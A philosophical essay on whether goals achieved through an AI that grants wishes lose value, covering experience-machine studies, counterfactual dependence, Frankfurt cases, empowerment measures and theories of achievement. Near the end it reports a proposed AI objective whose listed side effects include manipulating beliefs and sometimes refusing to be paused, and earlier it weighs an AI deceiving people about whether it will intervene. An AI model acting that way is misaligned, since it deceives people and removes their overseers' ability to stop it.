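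Objective-list theorists have to decide what is on the list. *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life* names agency and contact with reality as separate candidates, and cites Nozick's passage for them. The experience machine takes away both, so we can't tell from someone's refusal to use it which one mattered. The result machine removes only some agency and leaves contact with reality intact. A theorist who lists contact with reality but not agency should have no objection to it, while one who lists agency should count a loss, though perhaps a small one if the task was dull.

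### How a thing's origin can matter

Suppose a burglar steals a woman's wedding ring and her insurer replaces it with one that no jeweller could tell apart from the original. She may still feel that she has lost something for good. She valued the old ring because it was the one her husband put on her finger, and that history made no physical difference to it. On Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's account, she can value the old ring for its own sake because of that history.

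Origins do not matter for everything, though. People ask where a vaccine came from only to make sure that it is safe, and the source of a sick child's recovery matters just as little. The origin of a love letter does matter, as it does for the ring. With a proof, it depends on the person. Someone who only needs to use the theorem cares only that the proof is correct, but someone who spent ten years on it may value her own proof as she would a ring.

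The owner of the ring cares about one particular person, whereas the hollow-core critique requires only that some human brought the outcome about. Having some human source can matter too, as with an ancient handprint on a cave wall. If archaeologists announced that it was really a mineral stain, visitors would lose interest, because they valued it as a trace of somebody, although they never knew whom. A critic could say the same of theorems if people read proofs partly to see how another person thought, but it would be hard to say of a cure.

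Wells describes another way effort could matter. Moore also held that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Hard work might then make the combination of work and result better, even if the work has no value of its own. This would let a consequentialist agree with Metz about the button, but it also changes the explanation of what is wrong with using it. If one donor builds a clinic with inherited money and another builds one through years of labour, the two clinics treat their patients equally well. If the first case lacks anything, the lack is in the donor's life rather than in the clinic.

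Wells also warns that replies of this kind are too easy to make, since a consequentialist can answer almost any counterexample by adding something to the list of what makes consequences good. He quotes Elizabeth Anderson's complaint that this treats as a brute fact something that "begs for an explanation". The same complaint applies to a critic who says that human origin adds value without saying why. The marriage explains why the ring's history matters. For theorems, the most likely explanation is that proving one is an achievement, but then the critic has to explain why achievement matters.

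### What people choose in experiments

All this relies on intuitions about strange cases, and several philosophers have tested how stable people's intuitions about the experience machine are. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed four classes of first-year philosophy and marketing students. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 chose reality.

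Their reasons were often irrelevant to the thought experiment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of the students who chose reality rejected part of the set-up, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Philosophers do not seem much better at accepting the scenario as described. In a study by Löhr, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality rejected part of the scenario or added features of their own, compared with 39 per cent of other people.

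The best-known challenge appeals to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed reversing Nozick's question by asking people to imagine that they are already in the machine and may leave. Felipe De Brigard tried this with students in 2010, varying the description of their real life. The encyclopedia's figure of 13 per cent who chose reality comes from the version in which real life was in a maximum-security prison. Each version had only 24 students, so the figure represents three people.

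Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides. His readers advised a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. Boris had to choose permanently between the machine and reality, and a small majority recommended the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris's machine life was also far more pleasant, so someone who valued reality could still think the extra pleasure mattered more. Rowland therefore gave 81 people recruited online a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 recommended reality.

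The encyclopedia calls Rowland's survey badly flawed because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would want to. Rowland had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. That weakens the objection, although people who have just chosen an answer may look for a reason to justify it.

In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill, and the share of participants choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that the two cases are comparable. The pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, so the choice is between pleasure and feelings that suit their situation.

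| Experiment | What people chose between | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Staying in the machine, or a real life in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Staying in the machine, or a real life as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | Staying in the machine, or a real life quite unlike the one they know | 59% |
| Weijers, 2012 survey | Nozick's original choice | 16% |
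| Weijers, 2012 survey | A more pleasant machine life or a real life, for Boris | 55% |
| Rowland | Equally happy lives, for Boris | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven | The machine, or reality | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | The pill, or ordinary experience | 53% |

More recent work suggests that some of what looks like bias is attachment to other people. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that people who refuse to switch lives may have a good reason, because they would lose their relationships. Weijers tested this in *Experience Machine Experiments*, a 2018 conference talk. When he offered 140 people in the United States a permanent place in a machine, 42 per cent said they should accept. In a separate group of 101, who read that their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68 per cent said they should accept. Kawall had earlier argued, without an experiment, that most people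 would also refuse a happier and more productive life in the real world if they could never see their family and friends again.

Status quo bias therefore explains some of the reluctance, but probably not most of it. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, breaks down the 40-point gap between Nozick's scenario and the Boris case. Removing distractions from the story accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and dividing the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality for another 12. Only the last change targets status quo bias alone, though choosing for someone else may also reduce it. The bias also cannot explain Rowland's result, since Boris had spent half his life in each place. Rowland points out that De Brigard's reversed cases don't remove the bias either, because the machine is the status quo for someone already in it.

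De Brigard (2025) defends his position again in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adding risk aversion as a further explanation for why people would not plug in. He also points to Second Life, an online virtual world whose users find meaning in simulated experiences. Bramble thinks much of this misses Nozick's point. Bias might explain why we would not plug in, but that is a different question from whether plugging in would be best for someone, and most people still feel that it would not be. He accepts that bias could distort that feeling too, but this claim would need its own evidence.

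### Testing the result machine

None of these experiments tested the result machine, though an unpublished or little-known study may have. The well-known ones all concern simulated experience or a pill. Their results show how much people value reality compared with pleasure and company, but someone who uses the result machine doesn't give up reality.

The experiments also don't separate reality from agency. Weijers and Rowland both told readers that people in the machine felt as if they were striving for goals, "although you didn't really do these things". A reader who recommended reality for Boris might have wanted him to have real friends or to do things himself.

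A change of wording is weak evidence about which matters more. In a 2011 version of the survey, Weijers told students that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and about 60 per cent (75 of 124) recommended it for Boris. In 2012, when the text said that people only seemed to make decisions, the figure was 55 per cent. With groups of this size, the difference could easily be chance, and Weijers did not design the change as a test. But if people cared a great deal about agency, separately from reality, we might have expected a larger drop.

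A proper test would set both cases in the real world and keep the results identical. Participants could compare two strangers who are equally happy, have the same friends and want the same library built in their town. One organises its construction, while the other has a machine that does exactly what he would have done. Participants would say which life is better for the person living it and, separately, whether one library is worth more than the other. They could answer "equal" to either question. A second group could read about a sick child's recovery instead of a library. A critic of granted wishes should expect people to rate the machine's library lower. If they rated only the life of the man who used the machine lower, that would count against the critic.

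Status quo bias could affect this test too, since people may prefer doing things themselves out of habit. Kolber's reversal would help here as well. Readers could imagine learning that a result machine had produced everything they thought they had accomplished, and that they may now switch it off. If they did, they would get the same results but have to do the work themselves.

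## Help that cuts the link between choice and outcome

A result machine gives its owner exactly what she would have produced by working. An AI could instead decide how well she ought to do and bring her up to that level whatever she did. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky argues that people can lose something through this sort of help even when it leaves them richer. His argument concerns counterfactual dependence. An outcome depends on a choice in this sense if it would have been different had the choice been different. The argument doesn't need to assume that an outcome is better because a human produced it.

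### Help that leaves nothing to steer

Yudkowsky used to think it foolish for judges to follow old decisions, since later judges usually know more. He changed his mind when he learned that the practice makes the law predictable, so that people can sign contracts and plan around it. On this account, the law gives people stable conditions in which to improve their own futures, and does not have to make the world perfect itself.

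Yudkowsky thinks of living by one's own strength in a similar way. People push the future towards what they prefer, and they partly understand how their actions lead to results. A helper pushes the same future in roughly the same direction. If the helper is human, the person still has plenty to do, because no human can foresee and adjust every detail of someone else's life, but a superintelligence might be able to. The closest familiar case is parents and children. Yudkowsky notes that some children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund never become strong, though others do.

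Yudkowsky describes two ways such help can go wrong. It can be so strong that a good outcome no longer depends on the person's own choices, or people can believe it to be so reliable that they stop trying. The AI could keep people trying by falsely telling them that it would not step in if things went badly. Yudkowsky rejects this because people have preferences about the world as well as about their own state of mind: "I want to really steer my own life, not just believe that I do". Someone deceived in this way might keep working hard, but the result still wouldn't depend on her work.

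In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether two people in identical brain states could be having different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky answered that they could, because by "fun" he meant what is valuable in a life. As with the experience machine, a hedonist would have to disagree.

### Three ways to have a million dollars

Yudkowsky imagines a powerful AI whose goal is for a person to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 without help, so it gives her $250 and she earns the rest as she would have anyway. He compares this with an AI that gives her $1,000,000 outright and lets her earn $999,750 on top of it.

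He writes no formulas, so these are a reconstruction. Let *e* be what she earns by her own work. With a fixed gift of $250, her total is *e* + 250. With a top-up, it is the larger of *e* and 1,000,000, because the AI makes up any shortfall. With a large flat gift, it is *e* + 1,000,000.

| Her own earnings, *e* | Fixed gift: *e* + 250 | Top-up: the larger of *e* and 1,000,000 | Large flat gift: *e* + 1,000,000 |
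|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,250 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

If she earns $999,750, the fixed gift and the top-up both leave her with exactly a million dollars, $250 of it from the AI. But if she had earned only $500,000, she would have had $500,250 with the fixed gift and still a million with the top-up. Every dollar she earns adds a dollar to her total under the fixed gift, whereas under the top-up her earnings add nothing until they pass a million dollars.

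The large flat gift is the most generous, and it preserves the link as fully as the $250 gift does. So more help doesn't have to make outcomes depend less on a person's choices. An extra dollar may matter less to someone who already has a million, but she still gets it by earning it. One commenter on the essay mentions an unconditional basic income, which everyone receives and can add to by working. The top-up is more like a benefit that the state cuts by a dollar for every dollar a claimant earns.

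### Newcomb's problem

The AI in the essay hands over the $250 before the person does any work, which makes the case harder to judge than the table suggests. Yudkowsky presents two opposing views, which we can call the accounting view and the steering view. According to the accounting view, the person made 99.975 per cent of the money and the AI contributed 0.025 per cent. The AI paid and left, so if she had then done nothing, she would have ended up with $250. According to the steering view, the AI would have foreseen that she was going to do nothing and given her the whole million, so she would have had a million dollars either way and her efforts to steer were an illusion.

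The accounting view and the steering view describe the same AI, but the first uses the formula for the fixed gift and the second uses the one for the top-up. They differ on whether to hold the AI's gift constant when we imagine her acting differently.

A similar disagreement arises over Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers someone a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box, which contains $1,000,000 only if the predictor predicted that she would take only the closed box. "Two-boxers" take both because nothing they do now can change the contents, while "one-boxers" take only the closed box because people who do that nearly always end up rich. Yudkowsky attributes the steering view to a one-boxer, who assumes the AI's earlier gift would have been different if she had decided differently.

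Many philosophers would reject an argument that worked only for one-boxers, but this one depends on Newcomb's problem only because the gift comes first. If the AI instead waits until 31 December, looks at what she has earned and makes up the shortfall, it doesn't have to predict anything. Even a two-boxer must then agree that earning $500,000 instead of nothing made no difference to her total. A wish-granting AI that stayed around could easily work this way.

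Another objection from the accounting view is that the steering view makes a person's values depend on how the AI reaches its decisions. One AI might give her $250 because it gives everyone $250, and another because it has calculated that she will be $250 short. She would welcome the first gift and resent the second, which seems odd when the sums are identical. A commenter suggests that what matters is what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less, rather than its reasoning. Another adds that the result should change in proportion to the change in what she does. Caring about this is not so odd, since a friend who praises every poem a writer shows him gives praise that means little to her, even when the poem is good.

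Another commenter denies that the top-up removes the link. If she works, she earns a fortune and the AI adds very little. If she does nothing, the AI gives her a fortune. Her choice still decides which of these lives she has. This seems right, so we have to say which outcome we mean. Her choice affects whether she earned her money but not how much she has. Someone who wants to make her own fortune can still do so under the top-up, but someone who wants her work to decide whether she is rich or poor cannot have that.

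### When a guarantee is welcome

The steering view concedes that someone trying to cure cancer would not care how it was cured, or whether she or the AI did it, as long as it was cured. Yudkowsky thinks other goals belong to what he calls the "eudaimonic journey", roughly living a good life, and that people do care how they achieve these. He counts the desire not to be "optimized too hard by an outside agent" as part of human morality. However, *Free to Optimize* gives no general test for which goals are like curing cancer.

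The parents of a sick child want a guarantee that the child will recover whatever they do, even if they notice a symptom too late. The guarantee is worth having because the recovery no longer depends on their choices, so they could hardly complain that the AI had removed that link.

Suppose the AI promises the mathematician that it will publish a proof of her theorem on 1 June if nobody has found one by then. Her work no longer affects whether the theorem will have a proof in June, but it still affects whether the proof will be hers. That should be enough if she only wants to prove it herself. If she also wants mathematics to be different because of her, the promise takes away much of what she wants.

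A guarantee would be worst for the shy man who wants his neighbour to love him. If the AI would make her love him however he behaved, her love might have nothing to do with what he was like. But she might come to love him without the AI ever having to act, and then it is less clear that he would have anything to complain about.

### A backup that never acts

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, considers backups of this kind and attacks the principle that people are morally responsible only for acts they could have avoided. In his examples, a man called Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and obeys, he is not responsible for what he does. But if he acts only on his original reasons, Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as if nobody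 had threatened him, even though he would otherwise have given in to the threat.

To meet the objection that Jones was free to defy the threat and accept the penalty, Frankfurt replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to do a certain thing and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him comply, using a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones deserves the same praise or blame as if Black had not been there. He adds in a note that a machine could do Black's job.

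Now suppose an AI watches the mathematician at work, ready to slip the key idea into her mind if she is about to give up. She never comes close to giving up, and proves the theorem. She would have written the same lines for the same reasons without the AI, so by Frankfurt's reasoning, the proof is just as much hers. This seems right. A safety net doesn't make what people do less their own, at least if it has no effect on how they act.

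Yet Frankfurt also says that what Jones does is not up to him. Jones can settle only whether he does it on his own or because Black made him. Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) accepts that responsibility does not require control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) explains that Fischer and Mark Ravizza later distinguished guidance control from regulative control. In one of their examples, Sally turns right in a driving school's dual-control car. If she had tried to go any other way, the instructor would have taken over and turned right. She has guidance control because she steers the car herself, but lacks regulative control because she could not have made it go anywhere else.

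Yudkowsky objects to losing regulative control. Frankfurt's cases suggest that guidance control is enough for an act to be one's own, so Sally can be fully responsible for turning right in a car that can't turn left. But they do not show that regulative control is worthless, since she can still want a car that can turn left.

### Credit for what would have happened anyway

In the money example, the amount the person has is a consequence, and responsibility for consequences may follow a different rule from responsibility for actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a principle, adapted from Peter van Inwagen, that people are responsible for a consequence of what they did only if they could have prevented it. By this principle, the woman with the top-up is responsible for earning $999,750 but not for having at least a million dollars.

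William Rowe thinks people can be responsible for consequences they could not have prevented. In his example, a woman on a train throws a switch that sends the train down a track where a dog is tied. Unknown to her, someone else would have thrown the switch if she had not. The dog would have died either way, but Rowe says she caused its death and is responsible for it. By the same reasoning, she would deserve credit if throwing the switch had saved the dog.

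If a man rescued a child from a burning building while an AI waited to step in if he failed, he could truthfully say that he saved the child, but not that the child would have died without him.

The woman who earns $999,750 under the top-up is in a slightly different position from Jones, because the AI gives her $250. If she earned $1,200,000, she would be in his position. The AI would pay nothing, although it would have added $100,000 if she had earned only $900,000.

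Philosophers still disagree about whether Frankfurt's cases succeed. Naylor replies that Jones did have an alternative, since he could have refrained from acting on his own and left Black to make him act. Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to explain why Jones is responsible, because in the alternative Black would be controlling him. For the mathematician, however, the alternative matters a great deal, because what she cares about is whether she proves the theorem on her own.

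Other critics focus on how Black knows when to intervene. If he relies on a sign that guarantees what Jones will decide, something has already determined the decision, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still decide otherwise. Derk Pereboom replies with the case of a man who could choose not to cheat on his taxes only if a strong moral reason occurred to him. If one did, a device would force him to cheat, but none does. So he could not have chosen honesty, although nothing determined that he would choose to cheat. This dispute matters for an AI that would control people's decisions, but not for one that only tops up their income, because it can wait until the year is over and doesn't need a sign of what they will decide.

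Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, raises a more basic objection. Frankfurt's cases need a mechanism that could cause someone to perform an action he cannot avoid, and Alvarez argues that such a mechanism is inconsistent with what it is to act. If Alvarez is right, an AI could move the mathematician's hand but not force her to prove anything. That would be another reason to doubt that an AI can guarantee that she proves the theorem herself.

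### Measuring agency

Some AI researchers have tried to define agency precisely enough for a machine to protect it. Mitelut and colleagues argue that AI systems aligned with people's intentions deplete human agency, which they define as the future availability of goals that promote a person's well-being. They score each goal by how much it would contribute to that well-being and how able the person is to achieve it, then add up the scores to measure the person's agency. They want an AI to choose actions by adding this total to its estimate of how well each action fits what people intend.

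If the values of a person's goals were simply added up, a large gain in one goal could hide losses in the others, so the score of any goal that has become less valuable is multiplied by a penalty factor. Suppose a woman has three goals worth 10 each, and an AI's action would raise one to 25 and lower the other two to 5 each. The plain sum rises from 30 to 35, but with a penalty factor of 0.2 the total is 25 + 1 + 1 = 27. This is less than the original 30, so the AI should leave things as they are.

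The formula is flawed because the penalty multiplies whatever value a goal still has, so a goal reduced to zero incurs no penalty. If the AI raised one goal to 35 and destroyed the other two, the total would be 35 however severe the penalty. Mitelut and colleagues want to prevent this kind of trade. Subtracting a fixed amount for each lost goal would work better.

They expect AI to deplete agency because simple, predictable goals are easier to satisfy, so a system that seeks approval will tend to simplify what people want. In their simulations, AI could change people's goals drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. This is a reason to worry about AI that changes what people wish for, but it does not show that people lose agency when an AI grants the wishes they already have. The definition also misses the loss Yudkowsky describes. A guaranteed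 million dollars makes many goals achievable, so the top-up would probably raise a person's score.

A measure called empowerment comes closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work by Klyubin and colleagues in 2005. Empowerment is based on mutual information, which here means how much knowing a person's actions reduces uncertainty about the later state of the world. Klyubin's version takes the highest value any pattern of behaviour could give, while "effective empowerment" uses the person's actual pattern.

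Suppose the woman in the money example is equally likely to earn each of the three sums in the table. With either flat gift, her three choices lead to three different totals, so her choice carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information about how much she ends up with. With the top-up, every choice leads to $1,000,000, so her choice carries zero bits. The flat million-dollar gift therefore takes no control away from her when measured by empowerment, which is also the conclusion of the steering view.

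But empowerment depends on how many outcomes she can produce, regardless of how much they differ. If the AI left her only one cent of every thousand dollars she earned, her empowerment would still be 1.58 bits, although she would never make more than about ten dollars. Empowerment also depends on what we count as part of the outcome. If we include who earned the money, her empowerment with the top-up is also 1.58 bits, which is consistent with the commenter's view that the link was not gone.

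### When help for one person takes control from another

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) use effective empowerment to study bystanders. In one of their examples, a scheduling assistant keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can no longer arrange their own work. They built small simulated grid worlds in which a user and a bystander try to reach their goals while an assistant moves boxes that may be in their way. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, then measured how much less empowerment the bystander had than with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

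The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. Yang and colleagues also prove that the bystander must lose empowerment if the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough for the losses to outweigh any gains elsewhere. A more capable assistant did not always do more harm, and the amount of harm depended heavily on its training objective. The worlds are very simple and the simulated bystanders never adapt, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen among people.

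Yang and colleagues' way of measuring the loss is more useful here. Earlier measures of an AI's side effects are based on whether a person can still end up in a given state. They point out that the state may remain available only because somebody else brings it about. The bystander's different actions then all lead to the same result, just as every level of effort that yields less than a million dollars does under the top-up.

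An AI can preserve one person's link between choice and outcome by weakening another's. If the AI reserved a theorem for a mathematician by keeping her colleague away from it, his effort would not affect who proved it.

### Assistants that stop at the decision

Ellis and colleagues trained a coding assistant, called Empower, to leave important decisions to the programmer. They reason that a person's next action can't carry more information about the future than there is uncertainty about the action, so writing a line of code that anyone could guess gives the programmer little influence. The assistant therefore learns to complete code as long as a language model assigns the continuation a high enough probability, and to stop where the programmer's next choice is hard to predict.

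In a simulation where another language model played the programmer, the method raised the rate of correct solutions by an average of 192 per cent over a conventionally trained assistant. Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each person worked on a programming problem alone for 25 minutes, then with two assistants for 15 minutes each. The comparison assistant was the same model without the training, and it was limited to short suggestions.

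| Result | Empower | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Average suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The participants clearly preferred the restrained assistant, but perhaps only because its suggestions were half as long and less annoying. The study used only competitive programming problems and measured what participants liked, accepted and deleted, but not whether they had more control over the finished program.

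The method also assumes that whatever is predictable is unimportant, which may be reasonable for a small language model guessing the next line of code. But a superintelligence might be able to predict the mathematician's decisive idea a week before she had it, and by the same rule it should then write down the idea and the rest of the proof for her. The rule therefore leaves people less to do as the AI gets better at predicting them.

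Maximising people's power is not always safe either. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an AI that would increase a combined measure of human power and manage its distribution between people and over time. It lists possible side effects, including manipulating what people believe, sometimes refusing to let anyone pause it, and moving power from some people to others. It leaves open whether these would be undesirable, since they would occur only when they increased the combined measure. Yudkowsky would presumably object to the manipulation, because people do not steer well when they rely on false beliefs an AI has given them.

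Evidence from assistants already in use is more tentative. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) claims the first large-scale evidence that conversations with AI assistants have a meaningful potential to disempower people, and warns that training for short-term satisfaction may increase that potential in the long run. Its results concern only potential, and it calls for user interviews and studies that follow people over several conversations. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support human agency, acknowledges that some users may prefer assistants with lower scores. Perhaps those users are making a mistake, but someone who wants her tax return done may not want to direct the work.

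### Asking as a choice

In the money example, the AI decides, without being asked, that the person should have a million dollars. If she had asked for a guaranteed million when she could have asked for something else, her total would have depended on her choice. If she could choose among eight different wishes and the AI reliably granted whichever she chose, her choice could carry three bits of information about what happened next (log₂ 8 = 3). People who have to rely on their own efforts often have much less influence than that.

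This weakens the first premise of the hollow-core critique, that the AI brings a granted outcome about and no person does. If counterfactual dependence is the standard, the person who made the wish helped to bring it about. The premise is more plausible for an AI that predicts what people would wish for and acts before they ask. The result may be just what they wanted, but it would also have come about if they had never made up their minds. (If the AI's prediction follows every change in what they want, the result still depends on their desires, though not on anything they do.)

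Asking for something may still give a person less control than doing it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), which studies conversations with language models, points out that having the final say over whether to use an AI's work does not by itself give a person control over what the work does. A choice between yes and no carries at most one bit of information. Someone who commissions a house and accepts the finished building has made one large choice, while someone who builds it also decides where every shelf goes. The AI could ask the person commissioning the house about the shelves too, but many people in that position would rather not be asked.

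## Achievement when an AI does the difficult part

Someone who commissions a house makes a choice that the house depends on, but few people would call the house her achievement, because the builders did the difficult part. A critic of granted wishes can say the same about a theorem that an AI proves on request, and add that achievements make a life better. On this view, how much a person loses when the AI helps depends on what an achievement is.

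### Difficulty and competence

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises an influential account from her book *Achievement* (2015), which defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product. The product need not have value in itself. Climbing Everest is a great achievement even though standing on the summit has no value, but flying there by helicopter hardly counts because it is easy. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for someone with one arm.

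The competence condition excludes people who reach a goal while hopelessly confused about what they are doing. It still allows for luck, which played a part in the development of penicillin. *Review of Gwen Bradford* (Von Kriegstein, 2016) explains how Bradford's book measures competence and difficulty. Competence means having enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions cause the product, and a belief counts for more if it covers more of the causal chain. Difficulty depends on effort, and only effort above a certain intensity counts. Otherwise, very mild effort kept up for long enough would be more difficult than an hour of intense struggle.

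Bradford also explains why achievements are good. She is a perfectionist, meaning she thinks it is good for people to exercise characteristically human capacities. In her view, difficult activity exercises the will and competent activity exercises reason. A critic who accepts this can explain why it matters who proved a theorem, instead of treating it as a brute fact. A mathematician who finds the proof herself benefits from using her will and reason. The benefit is in her life rather than in what she produced, as it was for the donor who built a clinic through years of labour.

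### From a hint to a whole proof

Suppose the mathematician has spent four years on her theorem. If she finishes it without the AI, she meets both of Bradford's conditions easily.

Now suppose the AI hints that her problem about whole numbers becomes easier if she treats it as a problem about curves. She finds the proof a year later. The hint may have saved her ten years, but the process only has to be difficult enough, and another year of hard work surely is. The first four years probably count too, because they taught her how to use the hint, which wouldn't have helped a student.

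If the AI proves the key lemma, the smaller result on which the theorem depends, her credit for the theorem becomes doubtful. If only two pages of routine algebra remain, finishing the proof is easy and so isn't an achievement. Her four years of work were difficult, but they didn't cause the proof if none of that work went into it. If getting from the lemma to the theorem is also long and hard, she has at least achieved that part.

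She may also use the lemma without knowing why it is true, in which case she lacks beliefs about a large part of the theorem's proof. Studying the AI's proof of the lemma can give her those beliefs, but it can't replace the effort of finding the lemma, which is different work from understanding it.

If the AI gives her the whole proof, she has not proved the theorem herself. But a long proof can take months to understand, and if she masters it, she has competently done something difficult and gained her own understanding of the proof. That is an achievement on Bradford's account, though not the one she wished for. So even extensive help can leave her something difficult to do, unless the AI explains the proof so well that understanding it is easy too.

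### Whether effort is the right measure

Measuring difficulty by a person's own effort can make very unequal feats count as equal achievements. Von Kriegstein points out that, on this measure, winning Olympic gold was no more of an achievement for the swimmer Michael Phelps than swimming a mile within an hour is for a third-grader. Likewise, a weak mathematician who struggled through the last two pages of algebra might achieve as much as a brilliant one who found the key lemma easily, though few mathematicians would divide the credit that way.

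Karlan, in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, reports a counterexample from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji. A brother and sister in Elizabethan England are equally gifted poets. He has time to write and produces great poems, while she has to fit her writing around the housework and produces lesser ones. If difficulty adds value, her struggle should make up for some of what her poems lack. But her society wronged her by imposing that struggle, which kept her from developing her gift. Some difficulties are only obstacles, and removing them doesn't diminish the achievement. If the AI cured the mathematician's migraines, her theorem would take less effort, but it would be strange to say she had achieved less.

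Hirji thinks achievements can draw on capacities besides the will, including creativity. This changes which kind of help diminishes the mathematician's achievement most. The AI takes away more of her effort by doing ten years of calculation than by supplying one idea, but supplying the idea may take away more of her creativity.

Lederman's *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* describes the life of William Shanks, which tests the two measures. Shanks, a British mathematician, calculated π to 707 digits by hand in 1873, going wrong at the 527th, and later spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers. By the 1940s a machine could make the table in a day. Lederman feels sad about Shanks but does not grieve for calculation by hand. If most people react as he does, effort alone explains little of what we fear losing, and a critic should worry more about an AI that has the ideas than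 about one that does the calculations.

### Asking as an achievement

The mathematician could claim that she achieved the proof by asking for it. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) offer a way to judge this claim. They say that the value of an achievement depends on the value of the result, the person's causal role, their effort or sacrifice, and whether they acted voluntarily. No single factor settles the question. Effort is not necessary, since an opera that Mozart wrote easily may be as great an achievement as one that a lesser composer laboured over.

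A person who asks a wish-granting AI for a proof acts voluntarily, and the proof may be very valuable. Her request was also bound to succeed, so she did not merely get lucky, as a lottery winner does. But the request took her almost no effort, and she had no part in choosing the steps of the proof. Danaher and Nyholm make a similar point about AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. Its designers were not responsible for its particular winning moves, because it found strategies that surprised them. Someone who types a one-line request has done far less than those designers did.

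Some requests are much harder to make than others. An engineer who designs a car and leaves robots to assemble it has still done creative work. Mathematicians also give credit for posing questions. The Poincaré conjecture is still named after the man who posed it, although Grigori Perelman proved it a century later. If a mathematician spends years working out which conjecture is worth posing, the conjecture is her achievement even if an AI proves it.

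People who use today's AI systems may need practice at wording requests to get what they want, but a wish-granting AI understands a clumsy wish as well as a careful one. The only difficulty left is knowing what to wish for. That can be hard, but a parent with a sick child knows immediately that they want the child to recover.

### Changing the person instead of the task

An AI could leave the work to the mathematician and make her better at it. This seems to preserve her achievement, because she finds every step herself, unless the AI improves her so much that the theorem becomes easy. Her proof would then no longer be an achievement by Bradford's measure. According to Karlan, the philosopher Wang raises this worry about cognitive enhancement and extends it from brain implants to advanced tutoring.

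Karlan replies that people will use their new abilities to attempt harder things. As long as a skill is well below the limit of what humans can do, better training raises the level at which tasks become difficult. A theorem that once took a mathematician five years might become an exercise, and she could then spend five years on one she could not previously have understood. The reply is convincing for mathematics, which is unlikely to run out of harder problems. It works less well if she cares about a particular theorem, because she wanted to prove that theorem, not just something equally hard.

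The reply also works only if she attempts the harder problems herself. Tutoring and better health make her more capable, but she still has to do the work. An AI that proves the lemma does some of that work for her, however talented she is. An implant could blur the difference if it supplied finished ideas that felt like her own. To decide whether it had enhanced or replaced her, we would have to ask what she contributed between receiving the idea and writing the proof.

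If the AI does replace her, it may not achieve anything either. Karlan doubts that AlphaGo achieves anything when it wins, because playing well is not difficult for it and it probably lacks the beliefs that competence requires. A superintelligence might have such beliefs, but it would presumably find her theorem easy. The theorem could then be proved without being anyone's achievement. This comes close to what critics mean by "hollow", although everyone who needed the theorem could still use it.

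### Achievement gaps

Danaher and Nyholm focus mainly on paid work. They argue that automation creates "achievement gaps", in which a workplace still produces valuable things but the people there can no longer claim them as their achievements. The gap is obvious when a machine takes over a whole job. More interestingly, they claim that gaps can also appear when people keep their jobs and work alongside machines.

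People may then maintain the machines, much as a road crew looks after a musician's equipment. The concert depends on the crew, but the musician gives the performance. Or people may carry out a machine's plans, like warehouse workers who follow a route an algorithm chose. In both cases the workers' own tasks produce less of value and contribute less directly to the final result. Automation also tends to reduce the burden on workers. Where it increases that burden, as when drivers work longer hours for low pay, the increase may not add to the achievement. People who supervise machines keep more of the creative work, but Danaher and Nyholm expect only a few workers to have such jobs. The AlphaGo case suggests that even supervisors can lose credit if the machine finds its own methods.

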